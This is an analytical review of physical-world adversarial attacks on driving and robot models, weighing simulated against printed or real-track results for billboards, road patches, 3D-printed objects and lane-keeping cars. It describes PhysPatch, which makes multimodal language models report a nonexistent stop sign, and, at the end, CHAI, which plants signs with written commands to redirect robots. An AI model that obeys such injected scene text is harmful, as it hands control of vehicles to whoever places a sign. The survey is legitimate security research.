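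The optimised poster changed the labels over a considerable area around it, while the random one did not. Parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect weakened with distance between the camera and the poster. The street test has no accuracy score because nobody had labelled the images by hand. In its supplementary material (2022), the group describes the purpose of the test as an "illustrative evaluation".

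Rossolini and colleagues later found a way to put a number on each frame. They covered the poster in the recorded image with white pixels, ran the model again, and calculated

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{pixels outside the poster whose label changes}}{\text{all pixels outside the poster}}.$$

The advantage of this over photographing a plain object on another day is that the two images have identical light, traffic and camera position. But the score counts every change of label as an effect of the attack, even when the new label is correct. An ordinary advertisement would also score above zero, because it too looks different from a white rectangle. The proper clean baseline would be the score for a random poster, calculated in the same way.

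In a sequence of frames taken from a moving car, the poster's effect grew as the car got closer. Rossolini and colleagues note that moving patches into the real world reduces their effect. The size of that reduction can't be calculated from the frame-by-frame score, because it measures changed pixels, whereas the CARLA tests measure accuracy averaged over classes.

The poster was also much smaller than the simulated billboard, at 2 square metres compared with 28. With CARLA's default 90-degree field of view, the billboard is 300 pixels wide when it faces the camera from about 26 metres away. The poster would have to be within 7 metres to look as large. In all three CARLA scenes, a larger patch made the attack stronger, so a weak result on the street could be due to the poster's smaller size.

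### Is the billboard a practical threat?

Nesti and colleagues conclude that the attacks are "notably less effective in the real world" and question the practical relevance of attacking segmentation models. They say their street test was limited because it is hard to find a corner where the model works well and there isn't too much traffic, a large rigid print is expensive, and the weather changes during the day. They also couldn't use the scene-specific attack, their strongest in CARLA, because it needs a digital model of the street.

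Their doubts are reasonable when an attacker wants to hide a particular object. In the journal version, Rossolini and colleagues tried to make whole classes disappear from the Cityscapes photographs with a pair of patches designed to work on any picture. The score for pedestrians fell from 89% to 88% with DDRNet, from 76% to 73% with ICNet, and from 85% to 70% with BiSeNet, which was more vulnerable. The attack did make DDRNet mistake road for pavement, and its road score dropped from 98% to 12%.

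An average over a whole image can still hide a dangerous error. If a billboard changes the labels of a few hundred pixels where a child is about to step off the kerb, the mean score hardly changes. The supplementary material describes a milder case in CARLA, where parts of the pavement disappeared from ICNet's output when the billboard was close to the camera. A better measure for driving would count errors in the area the car is about to enter.

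The attacker also needs to know which model the car uses. A 200-by-400-pixel patch made for ICNet lowered ICNet's score on the photographs to 50%, but patches made for the other models left it at 62% to 65%, close to the 67% with a random patch. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found little transfer between models. In that study, the damage stayed near the patch in convolutional networks but not in vision transformers, so the reassuring result about distant pixels may not apply to newer designs.

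Nesti and colleagues did not test any of the CARLA patches on a real street, and left the transfer from CARLA to the real world for later work. A much simpler experiment shows that a patch can transfer from simulation to the real world. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), researchers trained a patch on rendered scenes of simple shapes, printed it and stuck it on a real cylinder, which the model then labelled as a cube. They collected 100 real photographs, from ten arrangements and ten viewpoints. The model had learned only from simulated images but still recognised the real shapes, so the researchers could use the same model in both settings. However, the patch was on the object whose label it changed, which is an easier task than disrupting the segmentation of a street scene from the roadside.

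### Billboards that change a steering prediction

*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) targeted a different kind of model, one that predicts a steering angle directly from a camera image. Neither study shows that a billboard can steer a car off the road, although both are sometimes cited as evidence that it can.

The first half of each study used recorded driving video, not a 3D simulator. Software replaced a billboard or sign in the recording with the adversarial pattern and ran the steering models on the altered frames. For the physical half, the researchers printed patterns, put them up beside a road and filmed them from a passing car. The measure in both halves was the difference between the predicted steering angles with and without the attack, which for frame i is

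$$e_i = |\theta(x_i^{\text{adv}}) - \theta(x_i)|,$$

where θ is the model's prediction. In a recording, the two versions of a frame differ only in the billboard, whereas on a road the car's position and the light may differ too.

These are open-loop tests, and a steering error matters only if it lasts. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L whose front wheels are off by an angle δ drifts sideways by roughly

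$$y \approx \frac{v^2t^2\tan\delta}{2L}$$

in time t. Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres that is travelling at 36 km/h, with its front wheels off by 2 degrees. It drifts by about 65 centimetres in one second but by less than a centimetre in a tenth of a second. *DeepBillboard* recognises the importance of duration and tries to make the error both large and long-lasting as the car drives by. But an open-loop test can't show whether the next predictions, made from the car's new position, would correct the drift or make it worse.

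### A dirty patch on the road

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, did include this feedback. They attacked automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, in the production system OpenPilot. Their attack is a patch that lies flat on the road and looks like dirt. It makes the lane-detection model output bent lane lines, so the car steers out of its lane.

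The main tests used 80 scenarios from recordings of real drives. Software drew the patch on the road surface in a frame and calculated OpenPilot's steering response. It then moved the virtual car accordingly and warped the next recorded frame to match the car's new position. The attack counted as successful if the car moved far enough sideways before a driver could be expected to react. It succeeded in at least 97.5% of the scenarios and took less than a second on average. The group also ran OpenPilot in SVL, the simulator that Shen and colleagues later used for their stop signs, and the attack always ended in a collision there.

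For the physical test, the group printed a miniature road with the patch on it, pointed a camera at it, and measured OpenPilot's steering angle with and without the patch. The test shows that the pattern can still bend the detected lane lines after being printed and photographed. The recorded and simulated tests measured how far a car would drift, but this one didn't, so the results don't give a retained effect.

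The miniature leaves out much of what makes a real road difficult. It uses a small print on smooth paper, with no coarse asphalt, tyre marks or water. The camera doesn't shake or pitch, and its images have no motion blur. Most importantly, the test is open-loop, meaning the steering command doesn't move the camera.

The study also tested a real vehicle, but without a printed patch. The researchers fed the effects of an already computed attack into the car's system to see whether safety features such as automatic emergency braking would prevent a collision, and the features failed to do so. This test supports the claim that such steering commands are dangerous, but the evidence that a full-sized patch would produce them comes from the simulations and the miniature.

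### Ten scenes in 2025

More recent studies attack new kinds of model, but they often start with photographs instead of a simulator. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) attacks multimodal large language models, which accept images and answer questions in words. Some researchers want to use these models to interpret scenes for self-driving cars. The attack tries to make the model report a stop sign that isn't there.

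The attacker doesn't need access to the victim model. The software instead uses several publicly available image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. It adjusts the patch until the street scene resembles a picture of a stop sign in those numbers, mainly by minimising

$$\sum_i \left(1-\cos(g_i^{\text{adv}}, g_i^{\text{tar}})\right),$$

where g_i^adv and g_i^tar are the outputs of encoder i for the altered scene and the stop-sign picture. A similar term compares details within the two images. GPT-4o chooses a suitable surface, such as a wall or the side of a parked vehicle, and the patch covers about 1% of the picture.

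Guo and colleagues first tested the attack on 992 driving photographs. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, rated how closely each answer matched the target description, and a similarity of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The success rate was 40.3% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Llama 3.2, 25.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was zero for all four models on the unaltered photographs.

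For the physical test, they chose ten scenes on residential and ordinary roads, with different lighting and viewpoints. They optimised patches for these scenes, printed them on an Epson printer and photographed them in place with an Honor 80 phone. They did the same with two older attacks, FOA-Attack and IAP. The table gives the number of successes out of ten, first with the patch added by software and then with the printed patch.

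| Victim model | PhysPatch, digital | PhysPatch, printed | FOA-Attack, digital | FOA-Attack, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total of 40 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

IAP failed in every case. Assuming the models never reported a stop sign in the unaltered scenes, PhysPatch kept 53% of its digital effect and FOA-Attack kept 25%. These figures are easier to interpret than the difference between a CARLA billboard and a street poster, because the scenes and models are the same in both columns. But this isn't a paired test in the sense used here, because the digital half has no 3D scene.

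With only ten scenes, two successes are compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%. GPT-4o's fall from five successes with the digital patch to two with the printed one could also be luck. If both printed successes occurred in scenes where the digital patch had worked, three scenes changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, all three would be failures one time in eight. Success fell for all four models, which makes a real loss more likely, but all four were tested on the same ten scenes, so the 40 attempts are not independent.

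The loss may be partly because the patches are so faint. To keep them inconspicuous, the default settings limit each colour value's change from the original surface to 16 steps out of 255, or about 6%. A printer or a change in the light can easily shift a colour by that much. For the street test, the group added the usual penalties for printability and smoothness and used expectation over transformation. They report that the attack still worked after slight changes in lighting and viewpoint.

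The victim models were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, not part of a working driving system, and no vehicle drove past the printed patches. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single camera view, whereas real vehicles may combine several.

### A 2026 attack with no physical success rate

AdvAD, a 2026 attack on object detectors, has extensive digital results but no comparable real-world results. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch against two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and shifted the weight between them during optimisation. They placed the patch in the middle of each object to be hidden, so it belongs on a vehicle or a person, not a roadside billboard.

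In the digital test, software added the patch to everyday photographs from the COCO collection. Averaged over three detectors, the mean average precision was 28.3% with the adversarial patch, 50.5% with a plain white one, 54.2% with a grey one and 56.3% with random noise. Even compared with the white patch, the strictest control, the adversarial patch lowered precision by 22 points, a difference that covering the object can't explain. On another collection of photographs, PASCAL VOC, the difference was 16 points.

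The group then placed the patch on the backs and sides of trucks in CARLA, but published only example pictures from this test. They also photographed printed copies of altered images, and put printed patches on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. The paper says the attack "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in these physical tests, but gives no rate or number of photographs and shows only successful cases.

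## Do 3D-printed objects fool a model as often as their renderings?

In the few studies that measured both, printed objects fooled models nearly as often as their renderings did. Printed objects fooled the models they were designed for in 59% to 92% of photographs or trials, compared with 81% to 100% for rendered ones. But most of the studies don't report how the objects they printed scored as renderings, so part of the difference may come from which objects the researchers chose to print.

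### From one file to a solid object

A 3D print is the closest physical match to a digital model that researchers can readily make. The file stores the object's shape, as a mesh of small triangles, and its texture, and a colour 3D printer reproduces both. Researchers don't have to cut up a flat print, stretch it over a curved panel or refit it to a car of another shape, as Di and colleagues did with the Peugeot. If a printed object fools the model less often than its rendering, a misplaced pattern is therefore an unlikely cause.

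Printing changes an object's colours and finish. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even with state-of-the-art colour printers, and the errors varied from one print to the next. Light may also glint off a glossy coating or catch on the fine layers of plastic, whereas the renderer assumed a matte surface.

Printer resolution also matters, particularly when the attack alters the object's shape. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, moved points on a traffic cone by up to 2 centimetres along each axis and printed the cone at a scale of 1:6.67. The largest shift along each axis was therefore 3 millimetres on the print, about eight times the printer's precision of 0.38 millimetres. They also checked that their shapes were printable, because a renderer can draw surfaces that a printer can't build, such as those with holes or with parts that pass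 through each other.

### A turtle and a baseball

Athalye and colleagues made the first adversarial 3D prints. They began with renderings of ten 3D models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi. For each model, they picked 20 wrong labels at random as targets and optimised a texture for each target, making 200 textures in all. Inception v3 then classified 100 renderings with each texture, in random poses. On average, it gave the target label in 83.4% of renderings and the correct label in 1.1%. With the original textures, these figures were 0.01% and 68.8%.

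When optimising textures for printing, they allowed for the printer's colour errors by changing each colour channel c, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

$$c' = m\,c + a,\qquad 0.7\le m\le 1.3,\quad -0.15\le a\le 0.15,$$

so a mid-grey of 0.5 could come out anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. They also varied the brightness and added camera noise. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the texture, so the printed patterns were probably more visible than renderings alone would have needed.

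They printed a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each by walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Printed object | Chosen label | Classified as chosen label | Classified as another wrong label | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the wrong labels that weren't the attack's target were still similar to it, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball.

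The printed turtle scored almost as high as the renderings' average of 83.4%, and the baseball scored 24 points below it. Together the two prints averaged 70.5%, 13 points below the renderings, but the choice of objects could explain the whole difference. The 200 rendered textures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and some scores far below the average, so the average of two picked at random would typically miss the overall average by about 15 points even without printing. Athalye and colleagues don't report how the turtle and baseball textures scored as renderings. They also chose the camera positions by hand instead of sampling them at random.

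The comparison looks even stranger if any wrong label counts as a success. The classifier mislabelled 98.9% of the adversarial renderings and 31.2% of the ordinary ones, so the attack raised the error rate by 67.7 points. It made no errors on the unaltered prints, so the attack raised the error rate by 98 points for the printed turtle and 90 for the printed baseball. The prints would then retain 145% and 133% of the effect measured on renderings, but only because the classifier recognised the unaltered prints more easily than the average unaltered rendering.

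### Twenty objects and three renderers

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, printed ten times as many objects. Their attack, TT3D, also aims at a chosen wrong label, but it is meant to work on classifiers the attacker never had access to. It reconstructs a mesh from a few photographs of an object and uses a small neural network to supply the colour at each point. It then adjusts this network, and a grid of numbers that feeds it, instead of recolouring thousands of points one by one. Direct recolouring fooled the classifier it was optimised against in 99.9% of renderings, but no other classifier in more than 9%. TT3D's success rate was about 11 points lower on the original classifier, but 52% to 89% on the ten others.

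The group rendered each of 100 objects from 100 random viewpoints. They attacked two older classifiers, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121, and printed ten objects for each. They placed every print on three backgrounds and circled it with a smartphone for about 20 seconds, keeping 200 frames per circuit. As with other attacks that aim at a chosen label, the clean baseline is close to zero.

| Test | Objects made for ResNet-101 | Objects made for DenseNet-121 |
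|---|---|---|
| Attacked classifier, renderer used for optimisation | 89.0% | 96.7% |
| Attacked classifier, Blender | 83.9% | 88.8% |
| Attacked classifier, MeshLab | 60.7% | 74.7% |
| Attacked classifier, printed objects | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| Ten other classifiers, renderer used for optimisation | 65.4% | 51.1% |
| Ten other classifiers, printed objects | 51.6% | 38.1% |

The figures for the printed objects are averages over the three backgrounds. The prints retained 93% of the renderings' effect on ResNet-101 and 85% on DenseNet-121, but only 79% and 75% on the two classifiers not used in the optimisation. This may be because a pattern that only just fools an unfamiliar model fails more easily when its colours shift.

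The middle rows show that the success rate for rendered objects depends on the renderer. Huang and colleagues rendered the adversarial objects again in Blender and MeshLab, two ordinary 3D programs, and saw "no significant performance degradation". Yet MeshLab lowered the success rate by 28 points on ResNet-101 and 22 on DenseNet-121, while printing the objects lowered it by only 6 and 14. If MeshLab had been used for the simulated half of the test, the attack would have appeared stronger in reality than in simulation, with a retained effect of 137% for ResNet-101.

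The background also made a large difference. The optimisation used plain white backgrounds, but the printed objects stood on real surfaces. For the same ten objects, ResNet-50, one of the ten other classifiers, gave the chosen label in 42% of frames on one surface and 85% on another.

The sample is small despite the 200 frames per circuit, because it contains only ten objects for each attacked classifier. If the scores varied between objects as much as they did for Athalye's renderings, an average over ten objects would have a margin of error of at least 13 points. ResNet-101's loss of 6 points is well within that margin, and DenseNet-121's loss of 14 is close to it.

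### An obstacle that hides through its shape

Colour errors matter less when the attack depends on shape. Cao and colleagues wanted an obstacle that a self-driving car would fail to detect with either of its main sensors, the camera and the lidar. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces, which produces a cloud of 3D points. Paint hardly changes those points, but a dent or a bulge changes both the points and the camera image. The team's software therefore starts with an ordinary object and shifts the corners of its mesh until the camera model and the lidar model both miss it.

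The four tests had quite different designs. The attacked models came from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The table leaves out results for other objects and models.

| Test | Adversarial object | Sensors | Result with ordinary object | Result with adversarial object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered into 100 recorded street scenes | Full-size traffic cone | Camera and lidar | Missed in 0% | Missed in 100% |
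| Real vehicle on a quiet road | Printed 75 cm cube | Lidar only | Missed in 15 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road in a laboratory | Printed cone at 1:6.67 | Phone camera and a smaller lidar | Missed at 1 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Closed-loop drive in the SVL simulator | Full-size traffic cone | Simulated camera and lidar | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

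The baseline for the recorded scenes is zero because the group kept only scenes in which the models detected the ordinary object. Other objects and combinations of models gave success rates of 91% to 100%. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so denting alone does not explain the attack's success.

The cube produced the most impressive physical result, an attack effect of 84 points at full size. Its retained effect can't be calculated because the study gives no rendered success rate for the cube. The full-size test also covered only half of the attack. The group lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera, so they built the miniature road. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reported a similar outcome for an earlier lidar attack, in which Apollo's lidar software missed a printed object in all 36 frames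 recorded from a moving car.

In a rough comparison, the miniature cone's attack effect was 85 points and the rendered cone's was 100, so the miniature had 85% of the rendered cone's effect. The miniature was tested at 20 positions, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. This is a same-method pair because Cao and colleagues generated a new cone from pictures and lidar scans of the miniature road, with versions of the lidar model made for the smaller sensor.

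Both cones stood at the same 20 positions, so we can check the normalised effect's assumption that an object missed when clean stays missed under attack. The models found the ordinary cone at 19 positions and missed the adversarial one at 18 of those. At the one position where they missed the ordinary cone, they found the adversarial one, so the assumption fails there. As a result, the formula gives 89.5%, while the true share of newly hidden cones is 94.7% (18 of 19).

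In the physical test of both sensors, the printed cone stood the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres away. The group estimates that a car travelling at 25 mph needs 7 metres to brake, so the cone was already too close for the car to stop in time. The rendered cone had success rates above 95% at 5 to 35 metres, but no test with both real sensors covers those distances.

The simulated drives show what happens if the attack succeeds throughout the approach. Apollo failed to detect the adversarial cone in any frame and hit it every time at 30 km/h. The group didn't repeat the drives with a real self-driving vehicle, for cost and safety reasons.

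### A roof-mounted object in 2025

In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to make such tests easier to compare. They put the adversarial object on the roof of the car to be hidden, an arrangement introduced in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020). The software starts with a flattened sphere and pushes its surface in and out until the detector fails to report the car, with a penalty that keeps the surface smooth enough to manufacture.

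They define the attack success rate as

$$\frac{p_o - p_a}{p_o},$$

where p_o is the detector's average precision on ordinary cars and p_a its precision on cars carrying the object. On recorded lidar scans, the optimised shape cost PointPillars, a 2019 detector, 44% of its precision. An unoptimised sphere on the roof cost it 26%, so more than half of the damage came from having an unfamiliar lump on the car. On scans generated in CARLA, the plain sphere did about as much damage as the optimised shapes to three of the five detectors.

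Cheng and colleagues then printed one of the simulated objects and put it on a small car in front of a real lidar. They report that the attack carried over to the physical sensor and conclude that simulation is an effective proxy for physical tests. But they give no success rate for the printed object and no result for a printed plain sphere. Without these, the demonstration can't show whether the optimised shape hid the car better than an unoptimised one would have. The group describes the experiment as small and leaves physical tests out of its standard protocol because they are expensive, complicated and hard to standardise.

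The simulated tests also leave out the intensity of the laser's reflection. A lidar records how strongly each pulse returns as well as the distance, and bare plastic may reflect the laser differently from car paint. Cheng and colleagues set the intensity to zero for every point to study shape alone. That is reasonable for comparing attacks, but the simulated results can't predict how a detector that uses intensity would respond to the printed material.

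### Printed objects and vision-language models

Researchers seem to have rarely tested printed 3D objects on models that answer questions about images. Guo and colleagues printed flat patches to test GPT-4o and its contemporaries, but those patches covered only part of a scene. Huang and colleagues showed renderings of their adversarial objects, not prints, to BLIP, a 2022 captioning model, and the chosen wrong label appeared in 32% of its captions. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests how well such models classify and describe digital 3D objects under attack, but it doesn't test printed ones either.

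The closest recent work, *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), attacks vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. It altered the surface colours of objects that the arm was supposed to handle. Like the FCA group's work with CARLA, *Tex3D* drew the object in a second renderer and pasted it into the simulator's picture, but it also matched the simulator's lighting. For ordinary objects, switching renderers raised the failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, a far smaller effect than in TT3D.

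A robot handling a cup sees it in hundreds of frames, and an error during the grasp does more harm than one while the arm is at rest. The software therefore gives more weight to frames in which the scene changes quickly. It also sets colours only at the corners of the mesh and blends them in between, which produces smooth patterns.

In simulation, an attack meant only to disrupt the task raised the average failure rate of OpenVLA, a 2024 model, from 24.1% to 88.1%. Random noise on the object raised it to only 31.1%. The same attack raised the rate for π0.5, a 2025 model and the newest of the four tested, from 2.8% to 69.3%.

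The researchers 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial objects and had a Franka Panda arm attempt each task 100 times. The arm failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with the adversarial objects in different positions. In simulation, it failed in 80.8% to 88.1% of trials with changes in camera angle and in the object's rotation and position. Flat adversarial patches were less effective on the real arm, causing failure rates of 41% to 51%, or 50% to 57% when the researchers optimised them for varied conditions.

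The raw failure rate fell by roughly 13 to 21 points, but we can't calculate from that alone how much of its effect the attack kept. Real robots also drop ordinary objects, and the comparison with flat patches leaves out how often they do. The attack would have kept about 67% of its effect if the arm failed with ordinary prints as often as OpenVLA did in simulation, and 89% if it failed with them only 10% of the time.

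### Rendered and printed results

For attacks that aim at a chosen label, the retained effects below take the clean baseline as zero. The rows don't rank the attacks because "success" is defined differently across them. It means the chosen label for the turtle, the baseball and TT3D, a miss by the tested sensors for the cone and the cube, and a failed task for the robot.

| Printed object | Rendered success | Printed success | Retained effect | Kind of pair |
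|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, Athalye and colleagues | 83.4%, average of 200 textures | 82% of 100 photographs | 98%, but not for the same texture | Same-method |
| Baseball, same study | as above | 59% of 100 photographs | 71%, but not for the same texture | Same-method |
| Ten objects for ResNet-101, Huang and colleagues | 89.0%, average of 100 objects | 83.1% | 93% | Close to same-pattern, but with fewer objects printed than rendered |
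| Ten objects for DenseNet-121, same study | 96.7%, average of 100 objects | 82.4% | 85% | as above |
| Traffic cone at 1:6.67, Cao and colleagues | 100% of 100 scenes | 90% of 20 positions | 85% | Same-method |
| Full-size cube, same study | not given | 99.1% of 108 frames, lidar only | none | Physical half only |
| Roof-mounted object, Cheng and colleagues | 44% of precision lost, PointPillars | no rate given | none | Demonstration only |
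| Objects for a robot arm, Chen and colleagues | 80.8% to 88.1% | 66.8% to 67.6% | depends on the clean baseline | At least same-method |

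## What happens when the attacked vehicle or robot moves by itself?

The best evidence comes from tests of a small model car, which failed less often under attack on a real track (22 of 36 laps) than in a simulator (32 of 36). Other tests have used a robotic car, robot arms and small drones, but none measured the same thing in both settings over enough runs to give comparable rates.

### Errors that grow and errors that cancel

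A model that controls the vehicle may correct an error in the next few frames or make it worse, and a toy calculation shows how much depends on the correction. Suppose that a lane-keeping car is y centimetres from the middle of its lane, that it corrects a fraction k of this deviation in each frame, and that an attack pushes it b centimetres sideways in each frame:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-k)\,y_t + b.$$

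The deviation then levels off at b/k. On a track 52 centimetres wide, a centred car has 26 centimetres on either side. If the attack pushes the car 2 centimetres per frame and the car corrects 10% of the deviation each frame, it settles 20 centimetres off centre and finishes the lap. If it corrects only 5%, it drifts towards 40 centimetres and crosses the edge in the 21st frame, which is about a second at 21 frames per second.

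The push per frame is the same in both cases, so a small difference between simulator and reality can determine the outcome of a whole lap. But a very strong attack can hide any difference between the two settings by throwing the car off the track in both.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) found a related problem even without an attack. They let three steering networks drive a model car and its simulated copy for 50 laps each. The steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the two settings, but the car's position on the track differed for all three networks. Comparing only the steering angles would therefore have wrongly suggested that the simulator matched reality. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections, perhaps because its images were noisier and its motors responded with a delay.

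Researchers therefore learn more from closed-loop simulation than from a test on recorded images. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that simulated robot runs track real results far better than offline measures do, although that finding concerns tests without attacks.

### A model car and its digital twin

Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, a 1:16 radio-controlled car with a camera and open-source self-driving software. They rebuilt its room and track in Unity, a game engine, and matched the simulated camera's field of view, height and frame rate to those of the real camera. The track was 11 metres long, with one left curve and three right curves, and the cars drove at up to 5 km/h.

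The three networks were DAVE-2, which Nvidia published in 2016, and two other public designs, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each turns camera images into a steering angle. The group trained every network twice, once on 30 laps that a person had driven in the simulator and once on 30 laps driven on the real track. All six trained networks completed their 50 attack-free laps without leaving the track, so the baseline failure rate is zero in both settings.

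The attack is a faint pattern covering the whole image, which software adds to each camera frame before the network processes it. The software creates the pattern by searching, on images from that network's own training set, for the smallest change that flips the network's steering output in a chosen direction. The researchers applied it at normal and double strength, either throughout the lap or only near a curve, which gave 12 attacked laps per network in each setting.

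They scored each lap by how badly it went and how early. If s is the sector of the track in which the car failed, numbered from 0 to 4, then

$$\text{severity} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car stayed on the track}\\ 1+(5-s) & \text{if it left the track but recovered}\\ 10+(5-s) & \text{if it left and could not return.}\end{cases}$$

| Network | Failed laps, simulator | Failed laps, real track | Same severity in both | Worse in simulator | Worse on real track |
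|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| All three | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 20 | 16 | 0 |

Overall, the attack retained 69% of its effect, but it retained 100% with DAVE-2, 83% with Epoch and none with Chauffeur. The 20 matching scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. With DAVE-2, the car permanently left the track in the first sector on every lap in both settings. That is the highest possible score, so these laps can't show whether the attack was stronger in one setting. In Chauffeur's four matches, the car completed the lap in both settings.

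Part of Chauffeur's difference may come from how the car's position was measured. The real car had no sensor for its position on the track, so the group trained another network to estimate it from the camera images. The estimates were off by 2.3 centimetres on average, but the network had learned from positions between the track's two edges and might miss a car that briefly crosses one. Four of Chauffeur's eight simulated failures were such brief departures. The totals for laps in which the car couldn't return to the track are 28 in simulation and 22 in reality, so by this count the attack retained 79% of its effect.

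### What was physical about the real laps

The real laps used a physical camera, motors and floor, but no adversarial object. Software added the pattern to the car's camera frames, so it was never printed, didn't change with the light, and filled the same pixels from every viewpoint. The test therefore leaves out most of the steps that weakened the printed patterns on cars and signs. A printed object on the same track would probably have caused fewer failures.

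The simulated and real cars also ran separately trained networks, each attacked with a pattern made for it, so the study is a same-method pair. Chauffeur's real-world version may have resisted the attack because real images are more varied, or because its training happened to produce a sturdier network. There was only one trained network per design and setting, and one lap per configuration, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

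Stocco and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They argue that a tuned pattern can exploit the more predictable pixel values in the simulator's clean images, while the noise and variety of real images disrupt the pattern. They could have tested this by running the simulator-trained networks on the real car, or by attacking several networks trained on the same laps.

### Ordinary image faults had the opposite effect

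The group also drove laps with 19 common image faults, such as blur, fog and low contrast, each at five strengths. Software added these to the frames in the same way as the adversarial pattern, but without tuning them to the networks. The effects were equally severe in both settings for 165 of the 285 configurations, more severe in reality for 76 and more severe in simulation for 44.

The car failed only slightly more often on the real track than in simulation, but its failures were more severe. Failed laps rose from 197 in simulation to 206 on the real track, while laps in which the car left the track for good rose from 152 to 191. The counts of failed laps show that not every kind of fault followed this trend.

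| Image fault | Laps in each setting | Failed, simulator | Failed, real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Contrast, brightness and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |

Only blur and the changes in contrast, brightness and saturation caused more failures in the real world than in simulation. A moving camera in a real room already produces some blur and uneven light, so the added faults may have degraded the images beyond what the networks could handle. The same blur and uneven light could also weaken a finely tuned pattern, which would explain why such patterns showed the opposite trend.

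### Can the simulator replace the track?

Stocco and colleagues conclude from the attacked laps that simulation overestimates the number of failures. They also conclude that researchers can reliably test attacks in simulation alone, because the results are likely to carry over to a physical car with the same network. These conclusions are compatible if researchers use the simulator only to rule out danger. No lap was worse in reality, so every configuration that failed on the real track had also failed in the simulator.

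The published scores are enough to work out the full table of outcomes that Lambertenghi and colleagues ask for. The car failed in both simulation and reality in 22 configurations and in neither in 4. In another 10 it failed only in simulation, so a researcher relying on the simulator would have raised ten false alarms. They would not have missed any real failures, because no configuration failed only in reality.

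The claim that an attack which fails in simulation will also fail in reality is weakly supported, because it rests on four laps, all driven by Chauffeur. Even if the laps were independent, Chauffeur passing all four would be compatible with a real failure rate of about 50%. The simulator also can't show how dangerous an attack is, since it predicted eight failures for a network that had none in reality.

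In the same study, the real car failed 25 of the 86 laps with altered images that the simulated car completed. The network's uncertainty might help predict many of these failures. The group measured it by processing each image repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and recording how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the laps with above-median uncertainty on the real track would have caught 21 of the 25 failures with about half as many runs.

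*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), a more recent study, shows that simulation can also miss failures that occur in the real world. The researchers searched for image changes that make a navigating robot fail and tested them both in simulation and on a physical robot. The simulation identified about two thirds of the changes that caused real failures. Another 28 looked harmless in simulation but sent the physical robot out of bounds. The researchers suggest sensor noise, friction, lighting and the robot's dynamics as possible causes, and they warn against treating a simulated pass as proof of safety.

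The two studies used different robots and different kinds of image change, so their miss rates aren't comparable. But the 2026 study had more real failures, so it gives better evidence on whether simulation can miss one. Simulation is useful for finding attacks worth testing physically, but much less useful for showing that the rest are harmless.

### Signs that give orders

Some newer robots use a vision-language model to choose their next action, and these models can read text in the camera image. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by placing signs with a written command, such as "proceed", in view of the robot's camera. The attacker needs access only to the model's outputs, not its internals.

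The attack first asks another language model for short phrases, tries them on a set of images and reports back which ones worked. It then searches for the phrase and colours that succeed on as many of the images as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f(p,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i\right],$$

where π is the choice of phrase and colours, g places the sign in image I_i, f is the victim model, p its instructions and y_i the answer that the attacker wants. The search draws random combinations, keeps the best and samples more often from similar ones.

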